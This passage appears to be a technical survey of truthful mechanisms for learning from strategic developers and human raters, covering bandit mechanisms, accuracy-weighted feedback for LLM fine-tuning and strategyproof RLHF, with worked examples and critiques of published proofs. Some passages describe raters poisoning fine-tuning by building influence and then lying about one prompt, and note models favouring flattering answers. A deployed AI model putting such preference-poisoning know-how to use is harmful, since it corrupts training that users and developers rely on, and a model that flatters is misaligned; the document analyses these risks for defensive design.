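*COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) checks each developer's promises against its competitors' results. To test developer A, the learner estimates the weights from every other developer's descriptions and rewards, so A cannot influence the standard it has to meet. When choosing a developer, the learner pools everyone's data, which removes the factor of √K. When developers are honest, regret is of order d·√T, ignoring logarithms. Under further assumptions about the estimates, regret in any equilibrium among N developers is of order d·√T + √(N·T).

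COBRA's weakness is that it relies on the competitors being honest. Suppose all but one exaggerate every number by 30 per cent. The learner will conclude that each feature is worth less than it is, so none of the exaggerators fails the test. It will also undervalue the one honest developer by about 23 per cent. Verma and colleagues assume that developers do not collude, and acknowledge that their estimates become biased when several exaggerate. The earlier mechanism's separate estimates need more data, but they prevent a dishonest majority from setting the standard for everyone else.

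In Verma and colleagues' simulations, COBRA had lower regret than both LinUCB and the earlier mechanism, even when all the developers were honest. The simulated liars exaggerated by random amounts, typically 10 to 20 per cent, and did not adapt to the test. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how fast COBRA learns than of how well it deters lying.

### When the user writes the description

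The threat of exclusion does not deter people who will never return. Hu and Duan (2025), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Linear Bandit Games with Private Contexts*, study users who each arrive once and describe themselves to the learner. For example, a patient joining a medical trial might misreport past side effects to avoid a new treatment that currently looks worse. The learner then draws the wrong conclusions about which patients the treatment helps.

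Upper-confidence-bound rules are easy to manipulate in this way, because a user who knows the rule can predict which description leads to which option. Thompson sampling is less predictable, because it picks each option with the probability that it is the best on current evidence. Hu and Duan prove that Thompson sampling can still reward lying and have linear regret in the worst case.

Their mechanism changes the Thompson sampling probabilities as little as possible while ensuring that no user can expect a better result from another user's description and that the overall probability of trying each option stays the same.

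Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, and both expect the old treatment to work better for them. Thompson sampling would give the new treatment to 20 per cent of the first type and 60 per cent of the second, so patients of the second type would claim to be of the first type. The mechanism gives it to 40 per cent of each type, so nobody gains by lying. The trial still tests the new treatment on 40 per cent of patients.

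If the types need different treatments, the learner can treat them differently again as evidence accumulates, because each type will then prefer its own treatment. Hu and Duan prove that regret grows only like log T when users' prior beliefs and the noise are normally distributed. Simpler truthful methods ignore users' reports when exploring, and their regret is of order T^(2/3), as in the two-phase auction.

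### Entering the same tool many times

A developer can also get more work by entering copies of its tool, without describing it falsely. Learners give every new option some trials, so the copies together get more trials than a single entry. Suppose a learner uses the upper-confidence-bound rule for 10,000 rounds with A, B and C, and the observed averages match the true ones. C, which is worth 0.4, gets about 60 rounds. If C's developer enters 100 copies, each gets nearly as many rounds as C did alone, and together they get about 5,700. The learner's regret rises from about 90 to about 2,900.

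*Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi, 2025) studies developers who earn a fixed share of the reward whenever the learner chooses one of their tools, and who can copy those tools for free. It cites a 2022 result that under ordinary algorithms such as the upper-confidence-bound rule, developers add copies without limit, which leads to linear regret.

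Under the 2022 remedy, the learner first chooses a developer based on the combined results of all that developer's tools, then chooses among those tools. Extra copies therefore compete only with the developer's other tools. If developers know exactly how good each of their tools is, they enter only the best one and have nothing to gain from copies.

Developers often do not know this before users have tried their tools. Shin and colleagues show that the two-level scheme can then fail if it uses upper-confidence-bound rules. Suppose a developer has two tools, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and copies one at random. If one is good and the other bad, copying the good tool helps the learner find something good quickly, while copying the bad one wastes trials. Because the rule tries tools in a predictable order, the gain outweighs the loss in some cases with a particular number of rounds.

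An algorithm is replication-proof if a developer always does best by entering each tool exactly once. With a single developer, this requires that copying a randomly chosen tool never lowers the algorithm's expected regret. The condition is also sufficient if the algorithm ignores the order in which the developer lists its tools. A simple method that meets the condition is to try every tool equally often, for long enough, and then commit to the best.

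When there are several developers, Shin and colleagues use this method first to choose a developer and then to choose one of its tools. The learner gives every developer the same number of trials, divided equally among that developer's tools, and commits to the developer with the highest average. It then discards the earlier results for that developer's individual tools and tests the tools again before choosing one. Discarding the results makes a developer's choice of entries easier to analyse, because the final stage is the same as it would be if that developer were the only one.

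The learner needs many trials to remove developers' incentive to enter copies. With three developers, two tools each, a million rounds and a smallest possible difference of 0.1 between a developer's tools, the method takes about 35,000 rounds to compare developers and another 12,000 to retest the winner's tools. Regret over T rounds is of order √(T·log T) when the number of developers, the number of tools and the smallest difference stay fixed. The basic version requires the learner to know that difference. Shin and colleagues describe ways to relax this requirement, but the guarantee then holds only for sufficiently large T.

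### Cheap new identities

This protection depends on knowing who entered each tool. If C opens nine extra accounts, the two-level scheme treats it as ten developers. At about 11,600 trials per account, C would get some 116,000 of the million rounds before the comparison ended.

Permanent exclusion is also weaker when developers can open new accounts. The grim-trigger mechanisms and COBRA all start with a fixed set of developers, so an excluded developer cannot return. On an open platform, B could promise 0.91, work for about 835 rounds until the learner excluded it, and come back under another name with a clean record. With twelve accounts, B could take nearly all of the 10,000 rounds and raise the learner's loss from 167 to about 2,000.

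Exclusion deters B only if a new identity costs more than B can earn in those 835 rounds. The learner could charge a deposit and keep it if the developer fails the test, or verify the company behind each account. A deposit large enough to deter B may also keep out an honest newcomer with little money, and an honest newcomer that overestimates its own tool would lose the deposit as well as the work.

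## Raters rewarded with influence for accurate feedback

Excluding a rater is a drastic penalty to base on a noisy result. A platform that hears from the same raters repeatedly can instead increase the influence of those who turn out to be right and reduce the influence of those who turn out to be wrong. This avoids the need to bill ordinary raters, which is the main obstacle to charging them for influence.

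In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) proposed a scheme for training language models that gives more weight to raters whose feedback proves accurate. They extended it in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026). The raters want as much weight as possible, perhaps because their pay depends on it. The platform can check their feedback because it later learns the right answer to every question it asked. "Truthful" here means that raters do best by reporting what they believe.

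### How the weights change

The scheme runs for T rounds, which might be a week apart.

1. The platform shows N raters a batch of prompts, each with two possible answers. One answer might say that a road is congested, and the other that it is clear.
2. For each prompt, every rater reports a probability that the first answer is the right one.
3. The platform averages the reports in proportion to the raters' weights and fine-tunes the model on the result, using DPO.
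4. Later it learns the truth, which counts as 1 if the first answer was right and 0 if not, and updates the weights.

Everyone starts with a weight of 1. The update is

w(t+1) = w(t) × (1 − α × mean squared error),

where the error is the gap between a rater's report and the truth, averaged over the batch after squaring, and α sets how fast the weights move. Suppose α is 0.1 and the road was congested. A rater who reported 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 and keeps 99.9 per cent of his weight. One who reported 0.4 has a squared error of 0.36 and keeps 96.4 per cent. All weights fall over time, but only their ratios affect the average.

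### Why squared error rewards honesty

Rewarding raters for accuracy can encourage them to misreport. Hao and Duan give the example of a rule that sets a rater's weight to 1 if his report is within 0.2 of the truth, to 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and otherwise to 0. Suppose a rater believes the truth is 1 with probability 0.6 and is otherwise 0. If he honestly reports 0.6, he will be within 0.5 of the truth only if it is 1, so he expects a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If he reports 0.8, he will be within 0.2 of the truth with probability 0.6, so he expects a weight of 0.6. Even reporting 0.5, which gives no information, would earn him a weight of 0.5.

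Squared error removes the temptation. If a rater believes p and reports r, his expected squared error is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The rater cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when r = p, so squared error is a proper scoring rule, like the formula used to pay the rain forecaster. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because a rater who believes the probability is 0.6 expects an average error of 0.48 if he reports 0.6 and only 0.40 if he reports 1.

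Under Hao and Duan's update, a rater's weight falls linearly with the squared error of their report, so the report with the lowest expected squared error also gives the highest expected weight. The weight after many rounds is a product of one factor per round, and a lie in any round lowers the expected weight in every later round.

This last step holds only if the rounds are unrelated. Suppose a driver thinks the chance of congestion is 50 per cent, but knows that congestion today would mean roadworks have begun, making later traffic easier for him to predict. If each unit of weight he keeps would then be worth 1.5 times as much to him over the remaining rounds as it would without congestion, his best report is 60 per cent, because keeping weight matters more to him if there is congestion.

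### The regret bound

Regret here is the platform's total squared error minus that of the best single rater. With α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), Hao and Duan prove that it is at most

3√(T ln N / 2).

The proof compares two limits on the total weight of all the raters. The total can never be less than the best rater's weight, which falls slowly because he makes few errors. But each round the total shrinks by about α times the raters' average squared error, weighted by influence. That average therefore cannot stay far above the best rater's error, or the total would eventually drop below his weight. This gives a regret of at most ln N / α + 9αT/8, and the chosen α minimizes this sum. Averaging the reports cannot increase the regret, because the squared error of an average is never more than the average squared error.

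With five raters and 500 rounds, α is about 0.053 and the bound is about 60, or 0.12 per round. This is a fairly weak guarantee. A platform that ignored its raters and always answered 50 per cent would have a squared error of 0.25 per round, so its regret could never exceed 0.25 per round. The bound falls below that level only after about 116 rounds, or more than two years of weekly updates.

Small steps also make it hard for a good newcomer to gain influence. If he starts with a tenth of an established rater's weight and his mean squared error is 0.1 lower, he may need 431 of the 500 rounds to overtake that rater, though Hao and Duan call this quick adaptation. But starting newcomers at a weight of 1 would be worse. After 500 rounds, an honest rater with a mean squared error of 0.1 has a weight of about 0.07, so anyone who opened a new account would have nearly 15 times his weight.

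### Exaggeration and agreement

Hedge, a standard method for learning whom to trust, multiplies each rater's weight by e^(−η × squared error), where η has the same role as α. This curve flattens as the squared error grows, so large errors reduce the weight less than proportionally, and a rater can gain by reporting a more extreme probability than he believes. If η is 1, a rater who believes 80 per cent expects his weight to be multiplied by 0.874 if he reports 80 per cent and by 0.881 if he reports 90 per cent.

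At the slower learning rates recommended in theory, the gain nearly vanishes. With η at 0.053, his best report is 80.5 per cent. When η is small, the exaggeration is at most a quarter of η. Since η shrinks like 1/√T, these lies should add regret of order √T at most. Hao and Duan prove that Hedge is not truthful, but not that its regret is linear. Its average regret did not fall in their simulations, though they do not describe how the simulated raters lied.

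A method based on expectation–maximization (EM) provably has linear regret. It infers the unknown truth from the reports and gives more weight to raters who agree with the inferred answer. Suppose it starts by assuming that each of five raters is right 70 per cent of the time, and four of them say "congested". The method then estimates a 98.6 per cent chance that the fifth is right if he agrees, but only a 7.3 per cent chance if he says "clear". He therefore gains influence by joining the others, even if he is fairly sure that the road is clear. In the worst case, one rater is always right, the rest are always wrong, and EM follows the majority for ever, losing 1 in every round.

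The median rule, which adopts the middle report, can do nearly as badly with the same raters, even if they are all honest, because it never adjusts for how reliable each rater is. Unlike Hao and Duan's method, neither of these methods uses the verified answers, so much of the difference comes from verification rather than from better incentives.

### A larger share of the influence

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of combining low regret with honest experts. Its experts forecast a series of events, and each wants the learner to use his forecast. An expert cares about his share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight would change nobody's influence.

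This makes Hao and Duan's guarantee look weaker, because their raters care about the weight itself. Freeman and colleagues note that under that assumption, which they trace to Roughgarden and Schrijvers, a proper scoring rule and a standard multiplicative update are enough for truthfulness. They also show that the same kind of update, with squared error, is not truthful when experts care about their share of the total weight.

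Suppose there are ten experts with equal weights, α is 0.5, and nine of them report 0. The tenth thinks the event has a 50 per cent chance. If it happens, his rivals lose half their weight, so each unit of weight he keeps is worth a larger share. He can therefore raise his expected share by reporting more than 50 per cent. Reporting 62 per cent raises it from 12.57 to 12.66 per cent in the next round. With the α that Hao and Duan would choose for 500 rounds, his best report is about 51 per cent, so this incentive to misreport is also small when weights change slowly.

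Freeman and colleagues remove it with a rule they call the Weighted-Score Update. If s is an expert's share, L his loss, and M the average loss of all the experts weighted by their shares, his new share is

s × (1 − η(L − M)).

In effect, each expert bets a fraction η of his share on forecasting better than average. The shares still add up to 1 without the rescaling that created the incentive to lie. An expert's new share falls linearly with his loss, so he maximises it by reporting honestly. Regret is at most 2√(T ln K) for K experts, slightly better than Hao and Duan's bound, and the result also holds when the learner averages the forecasts. Hao and Duan cite this work but do not include the rule in their comparisons.

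The guarantee covers only an expert's share in the next round. An expert who thinks further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, though the gain was negligible in the examples Freeman and colleagues found. They also describe a method that is truthful for such experts. It draws a winner at random for each past event, with better odds for better forecasts, and follows the expert with the most wins. They could not prove that its regret is sublinear. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) studies how to combine low regret with strict honesty for experts who look ahead.

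Freeman and colleagues tested their rules on forecasts of American football games from a public contest. In the 2018–19 season, 302 people forecast all 267 games. The Weighted-Score Update, which is truthful, had almost the same regret as the standard multiplicative rule, while Hedge did better than both. The test did not measure how much dishonesty the truthful rule prevents, because every method received the same forecasts.

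### Consulting one rater at a time

Because asking every rater about every prompt is expensive, Hao and Duan's second mechanism lets the platform consult one rater per round and train only on that rater's report. This is a bandit problem with raters as the arms, so the platform has to explore by sometimes consulting raters who currently look worse.

It picks each rater with probability θ, his weight divided by the total. Each rater also has a score g, which starts at 1. After consulting a rater whose mean squared error is E, the platform updates

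g → g × [1 − α × E × (1 − α/θ) / θ]

and sets his weight to (1 − β)g + β. The other raters keep their weights. Dividing by θ makes up for the rounds in which the platform did not ask. If it consults someone one time in ten, each of his errors counts about ten times as much. The constant β keeps every weight above zero, so the platform never stops consulting anyone. The chosen rater's weight still falls in a straight line with his squared error, so an honest report maximises his expected weight in the next round.

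Hao and Duan set α = √(ln N / (7NT)) and β = 2αN, and claim a regret of at most 2√(7NT ln N). For five raters (N) and a million rounds (T), this bound is about 15,000.

Earlier truthful methods for this setting had weaker guarantees. Freeman and colleagues adapted their rule by mixing in some uniformly random choices, and proved a bound of

2(4T)^(2/3) × (K ln K)^(1/3),

or about 101,000 in the same example. They left open whether a truthful method could do better. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) gives a lower bound on this algorithm's regret, and Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, state that it cannot beat order T^(2/3) in the worst case however one tunes it.

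The limit comes from that algorithm, not from the problem itself. Zimmert and Marinov reduced the regret to order √(K·T·log K) by multiplying each observed loss by 1 − η/θ before using it. This slightly reduces the recorded losses of experts whom the learner rarely consults, which cancels the part of the bound that had been too large. They also give another truthful algorithm whose regret grows only like log T when the losses come from a fixed distribution and one expert is clearly best. Their experts care about their share, the probability that the learner chooses them next, so the √T rate does not depend on Hao and Duan's easier assumption that raters care about the weight itself. Hao and Duan's update contains the same correction factor, although they do not cite the earlier paper.

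### A gap in the proof

The published proof of the √T bound for the one-rater mechanism is invalid. Hao and Duan replace 1/N by 2β/N and treat this as an increase, which requires β to be at least ½. But the proof assumes that β is at most ½, and the β they choose goes to zero as T grows.

This slip in the algebra matters because every rater's score g can only fall, while β stays fixed. Over a long enough run, all the scores drop far below β, all the weights end up close to β, and the platform is again choosing at random.

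Suppose the best of five raters is 89 per cent sure each time and right 89 per cent of the time, so his mean squared error is about 0.1. The other four always answer 50 per cent, so their error is 0.25. If the published update is applied to these average errors for a million rounds, the chance of consulting the best rater rises to about 84 per cent by round 120,000. It then falls below 50 per cent around round 235,000 and is close to 20 per cent from about round 420,000. Total regret is roughly 100,000, which is more than six times the claimed bound and not much better than the 120,000 from choosing at random throughout.

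Hao and Duan's simulation did not show this problem because its best rater was nearly perfect. His reports were within 0.1 of the truth, so his mean squared error was about 0.003 and his score hardly fell in 2,500 rounds. They report that the chance of choosing him rose to nearly 80 per cent, and the same arithmetic gives 79 per cent. The obvious fix is to apply the minimum to the raters' shares instead of their weights, as Freeman and colleagues and Zimmert and Marinov do. The mechanism that consults everyone does not have this problem because it has no fixed minimum.

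### Experiments with language models

In the 2024 experiments, a language model wrote two summaries of each Reddit post. Hao and Duan generated both the raters' preferences and the true answers at random. Average regret fell towards zero under their mechanism, but not under simple averaging or the median. The experiments checked the arithmetic of the weights, but no human judged the summaries.

The raters in the 2026 experiments were radio receivers with different levels of noise and bias, and their task was to tell whether a radio channel was busy or idle. The data were real measurements covering about 500,000 transmissions over four channels. Hao and Duan fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the smallest with 124 million parameters. They ran 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test prompts.

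They compared their mechanism with Hedge, EM, the median and two other ways of combining reports. Theirs had the highest win rate for every model size. It also had the highest win rate when the platform consulted one receiver per round, although all the methods did worse in that case. The win rate fell somewhat with more raters, because finding the best ones took longer. The paper shows the win rates only in plots.

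"Win rate" here means the share of test prompts that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original GPT-2 gets wrong. It does not count new mistakes. Since the only answers are "busy" and "idle", a model that reversed all of GPT-2's answers would get the highest possible win rate, even if GPT-2 had been right most of the time. Ordinary accuracy would have been a better measure. Twenty rounds is also too few for the theory to explain the result, because the regret bound with five raters is still 0.6 per round, more than twice the error of always answering 50 per cent.

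### When the truth is wrong or never arrives

For traffic and radio channels, the platform can check later whether raters were right. Hao and Duan cite a Californian system of nearly 40,000 road-surface sensors, whose data reach navigation companies after a delay. The data arrive too late to replace the raters but can be used to score them.

If verification gives the wrong answer with probability ε, independently of everything else, a rater does best by moving his report slightly towards 50 per cent. If ε is 0.1, a rater who thinks the probability is 90 per cent should report 82 per cent. Hao and Duan prove that a rater's best report never differs from his true belief by more than ε, and that average regret rises by at most 2ε per round. They did not test this experimentally.

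Independent mistakes are easier to handle than shared ones. In the 2024 version, the platform learned the true preference from its customers' experience, which in practice would probably mean more ratings. If customers favour flattering answers, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, the scheme gives the most weight to the raters who best predict that preference, and a rater who honestly judged the flattering answer worse would lose influence.

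Many questions, such as which of two poems is better, have no answer that can be verified. The usual substitute for verification is peer prediction, which scores a rater by how well his report predicts another rater's. In a version published by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser in 2005, the platform needs to know how reports relate to quality. Suppose half of all answers are good, and that 80 per cent of raters like a good answer and 30 per cent like a bad one. A rater who likes an answer should then expect another rater to like it with probability 66 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if he dislikes it. The platform turns his report into the matching forecast and gives the rater a score of 1 minus the forecast's squared error.

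If the other rater is honest, a rater who likes the answer expects to earn 0.78 for saying so and 0.71 for denying it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but a less profitable one than everybody saying "like" without reading the answer, which earns each rater 0.89. The schemes that pay less for common answers are meant to fix this. A platform could use such scores to set raters' weights instead of their payments, but raters who agreed to lie would then gain influence too.

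### What the weight is for

Raters may also care about something other than their expected weight. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting contest, scored its own forecasters and gave the top 2 per cent perks such as paid travel to conferences. A forecaster just below the cut-off gains little from a slightly better expected score, and may do better by making bold forecasts and hoping they turn out right. Hao and Duan's guarantee does not cover such a forecaster, because it assumes that raters care only about expected weight.

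It also leaves out raters who care about the model's output. Both papers describe people who want to pull the result towards their own preferences, but measure those people's success only by their weight. An attacker could report honestly for hundreds of rounds to build up most of the influence, then lie about the one subject that matters to him. With five raters, 500 rounds and 20 prompts in each batch, even a completely false answer to one prompt would reduce his weight by less than 0.3 per cent. If he held 90 per cent of the total weight by then, his report would almost entirely determine what the model learned from that prompt.

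## Raters who want to change what the model does

Hao and Duan's scheme does not cover questions with no true answer to check against, or raters who care about how the model behaves. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a developer can train on the conflicting preferences of such raters in a way that makes honest labelling best for each of them, without paying anyone.

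In their model, each of k raters labels a fixed list of n comparisons between two answers. The learner knows d features of every answer, such as how warm or how detailed it is. A rater values an answer at

θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d,

where the φs are the answer's features and the θs are his private weights. He usually picks the answer he values more, with the same probability formula that Chatbot Arena uses for its ranking. A policy is the trained model's way of choosing answers. Each rater wants the policy that is worth most to him, and the developer wants the one with the highest welfare, meaning its average value across raters. A rater misreports by labelling as if he had other weights.

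### Exaggeration and the median

Suppose warmth is the only feature, and the developer can set it at any level z from −1 to 1. Three raters have weights of 1, 1 and −1. A learner that averages the weights gets 1/3, so it sets z = 1, and welfare is 1/3. If the third rater reports −3 instead, the average becomes −1/3 and the learner sets z = −1. Welfare falls to −1/3, but the third rater's value rises from −1 to 1.

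A rater whose true weight on warmth is −1 can report −3 by picking the colder answer more consistently. When two answers differ in warmth by 1, a rater with a weight of −1 picks the colder one 73 per cent of the time, and a rater with a weight of −3 picks it 95 per cent of the time, so nobody can tell from a single label that he is lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting by the weights behind the labels, because a rater who changes one label may only be correcting a mistake.

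A learner that takes the median weight gets 1 whether the third rater reports −1 or −3, so z stays at 1. But the median also ignores strong feelings that are real. If the true weights are 1, 1 and −5, the learner still picks z = 1, which gives a welfare of −1, although z = −1 would give 1.

Averaging finds that better policy only if everyone is honest. The first rater could bring z back to 1 by reporting 5. If the learner caps weights at 10 and all three raters exaggerate up to the cap, the average is 10/3 and z is again 1. With one feature and an odd number of raters, the median picks the same policy that averaging picks when everyone exaggerates as much as possible.

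### Ordinary training as a vote

Standard preference tuning pools all the labels and fits one reward model to them, without estimating each rater's weights. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the resulting model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

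Voters can manipulate a Borda count by ranking a strong competitor lower than their true preference. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, an average of 80 per cent. B averages 70 per cent, so A comes first. If B's two supporters falsely say they prefer C to A, A's average drops to 60 per cent and B wins.

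Pooling also hides how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. A few students lose information they badly need, which gives them a strong reason to exaggerate in their feedback. The paper's remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. This helps developers notice disagreement but does not give raters a reason to be honest.

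### One rater against the rest

Some newer methods do estimate preferences separately. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of welfare, and MaxMin-RLHF maximises the value to whoever is worst off. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate both.

For the first method, suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer a scores 0.5 on both features, while answer b scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, a wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, with a weight of −1, a's reported total drops to 0.5 and b wins. This raises the first rater's true score from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other's from 0.5 to 0.

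One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose four raters each put a weight of 0.25 on detail, and a fifth puts a weight of 1 on humour. Answer a scores 0.9999 on detail and 0 on everything else. Answer b scores 0.01 on humour and 0.99995 on bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the fifth rater claims to put all his weight of 1 on bullet points, b wins by 0.99995 to 0.9999. He gains 0.01, and the total value to all five raters falls from almost 1 to 0.01.

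The attack succeeds because the honest raters' preferences are weak. If each had put a weight of 1 on detail, their total would have been about 4, and the attacker could not have outweighed them without claiming a much larger weight. Taking the median would have stopped him in either case, because four of the five raters put no weight on bullet points. It would also stop a lone user from promoting an invented animal that nobody else has an opinion about, as in Hillel and colleagues' attack, but for the same reason it would stop a lone expert from correcting a real mistake.

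### Why honesty has a price

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any method that is strategyproof for all possible preferences and uses no payments achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of raters. When the best possible welfare is close to 1, this means a loss of at least (k − 1)/k, or 0.9 with ten raters, however much data the learner has.

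The proof treats training as an election in which raters vote on answers. Suppose each possible answer has its own feature, so raters can rank the answers in any order. Every rater values his favourite at 1, his second choice at just under 1, and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method, meaning one where no rater can ever gain by lying, then gives a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, states that if at least three candidates can win, a strategyproof voting rule must be a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite.

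The training method must therefore either follow one rater's preferences or choose between only two answers. If it follows one of the k raters, his favourite may be worthless to everyone else while they all love his second choice, so the total value is 1 instead of almost k. If it chooses between only two answers, both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

Choosing at random does not obviously help. Suppose k raters each have a different favourite but share a second choice that they like almost as much. Obeying a randomly chosen rater gives a total utility of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost k. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a later theorem of Gibbard's to extend their limit to random methods. The theorem states that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and choices between two fixed candidates.

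This extension has a gap because its proof considers only one pattern of preference strengths, while Gibbard's later theorem requires that nobody can gain by lying, however strongly he prefers one candidate to another. Training methods can respond to the strength of preferences, which allows other strategyproof rules. For example, a learner could let a rater choose between answer B for certain and an even chance of A or C. He has no reason to lie, and his choice depends on how much he likes B, so this rule is not one of the two kinds in the theorem. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, note that describing all strategyproof lotteries for people with such preferences is a long-standing open problem. The gap does not affect the proof for methods that do not randomise.

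### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by restricting the problem and accepting only approximate honesty. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs), which are the weights that make each rater's labels most probable.

1. The learner estimates each rater's weights from his own labels.
2. Around each estimate it draws a confidence set, which contains the weights behind his labels with high probability.
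3. It picks one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and takes the median for each feature separately. Repeating this for every possible pick gives a set of plausible medians.
4. It scores each policy by its lowest value under any of those medians.
5. It chooses the policy with the highest score.

If the learner had the exact reported weights, honest reporting would always be a rater's best strategy. The learner would set each feature as high or as low as possible, depending on the sign of its median weight. A rater who agrees with that choice has nothing to gain by misreporting. A rater who disagrees cannot move the median across zero by exaggerating, and reporting the opposite preference would only help the other side.

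Estimation errors create a small incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the raters' weights for warmth are 3, 1 and −1, and each estimate could be off by up to 1.2 in either direction. If the estimates are correct, the plausible medians run from −0.2 to 2.2. Warmth could therefore be good or bad, so the learner chooses z = 0. If the second rater, whose true weight is 1, labels as if it were 2, the medians run from 0.8 to 3.2. The learner then chooses z = 1, and his value rises from 0 to 1.

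Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, rater i can gain no more than a constant times

κᵢ·√((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κᵢ measures how well his comparisons cover the possible policies. With 100 times as many comparisons, the limit falls to a tenth.

The constant can be large because it includes the factor 2 + e^S + e^(−S), where S is the largest value an answer can have. This factor is about 5 if S is 1 and 150 if S is 5, so the second case needs almost 900 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. When raters feel strongly, they nearly always pick the same way, so their labels reveal little about exactly how strongly they feel.

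The remaining exaggeration can make the policy worse, contrary to the paper's argument. It protects the median's choice, which may be the wrong one. In the example, exaggeration raises welfare from 0 to 1. But suppose the true weights are 1, 1 and −5, with the same margins. If the first two raters both label as if their weights were 2, z rises from 0 to 1 and welfare falls from 0 to −1.

### Comparisons that keep raters honest

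The coverage term κᵢ connects honesty with exploration. Write x for the difference in features between the two answers in a comparison, and Σᵢ for the average of xxᵀ over rater i's comparisons. If z is now the list of average features that a policy produces, then

κᵢ = the maximum of √(zᵀΣᵢ⁻¹z) over all policies.

This is large if the comparisons say little about some policy the developer could choose.

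For example, suppose the features are warmth and detail, each ranging from −1 to 1. In 99 of every 100 comparisons, one answer is warmer and more detailed by 1. In the remaining one, the warmer answer is less detailed. The square-root term is about 1 for a warm, detailed policy but 10 for a warm, terse one, so κ is 10. If the two kinds of comparison were equally common, κ would be about 1.4. The 99-to-1 split therefore requires about 50 times as many comparisons to give the same limit on the gain from lying.

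If raters are honest, the lopsided list of comparisons could be good enough. Guarantees for learning from fixed data usually require good coverage of only the best policy, and the list covers that policy well if it is the warm, detailed one. But a rater who lies may push the learner towards any policy, so the comparisons have to cover all of them. A developer who asks only about answers close to the current model's would learn how to improve that model but would leave raters more room to exaggerate.

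Raters cannot change κ, because it depends on which pairs they see, not on how they label them. If the developer only needs honesty to be an approximate equilibrium, it is enough for the pairs to give good coverage of the policy that honest labels would produce.

### How good the chosen policy is

If all raters are honest, or if each uses a strategy that is never worse than any other, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss in welfare by a constant times

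√(d·log(k/δ) / k) + k·c·√((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where c measures how well the least informative rater's comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is for using a median instead of an average, and the second is for estimation errors.

More raters reduce the first term and increase the second. With ten features, 100 raters, 10,000 comparisons each and 95 per cent confidence, the terms are 0.87 and 4.2 if c and the constants are 1. That guarantees very little, because the loss could not exceed 6.3 anyway if each rater's weight vector has length at most 1 and features range from −1 to 1. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would take about 18 million comparisons per rater. The factor k may come from the proof rather than the method, since a median never moves further than the largest change in any of its inputs.

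The first term has a more serious problem. According to the preprint's proof, the median of many raters' weights approaches their average, which is true of a symmetrical population but not of a lopsided one. Suppose two-thirds of people have a weight of 1 and the rest have −5. The average is −1, but the median of a large sample is almost certain to be 1. Adding raters then makes the learner more likely to choose the wrong policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues still state in the abstract of their paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that the method converges to the best policy as raters and samples increase. That can be true only if the median weight has the same sign as the average for every feature that matters.

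The preprint has no experiments, so it offers no evidence about how the method performs on a language model or whether real raters would exaggerate less.

### Features that cannot vary independently

The method's guarantees also require that the average features of all possible policies fill a hyperrectangle, which is a rectangle in any number of dimensions. This means the developer can change each feature without affecting the others. The assumption rules out the elections used in the impossibility proof, where giving one answer more often means giving the others less often.

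Without it, raters can manipulate even a median of exactly known weights. Suppose the developer can choose only between the earlier answers a and b, where a scores 0.5 on detail and warmth and b scores 0.75 on detail alone. Three raters have these weights:

| Rater | Detail | Warmth | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.4 | b |
| Second | 0 | 1 | a |
| Third | 0.5 | 0 | b |

The median weights are 0.5 for detail and 0.4 for warmth, so the learner scores a at 0.45 and b at 0.375, and chooses a. If the first rater claims not to care about warmth, the median weight for warmth drops to zero and the learner chooses b, which that rater prefers.

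Real features are often linked. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer. The assumption also makes it hard to represent someone who wants moderate warmth, because a single weight can only express a wish for more or less. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that adding features allows for more complicated preferences, and adding the square of warmth would work here. But a developer cannot vary warmth and its square independently, so the policies would no longer fill a hyperrectangle.

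### Voting on each question

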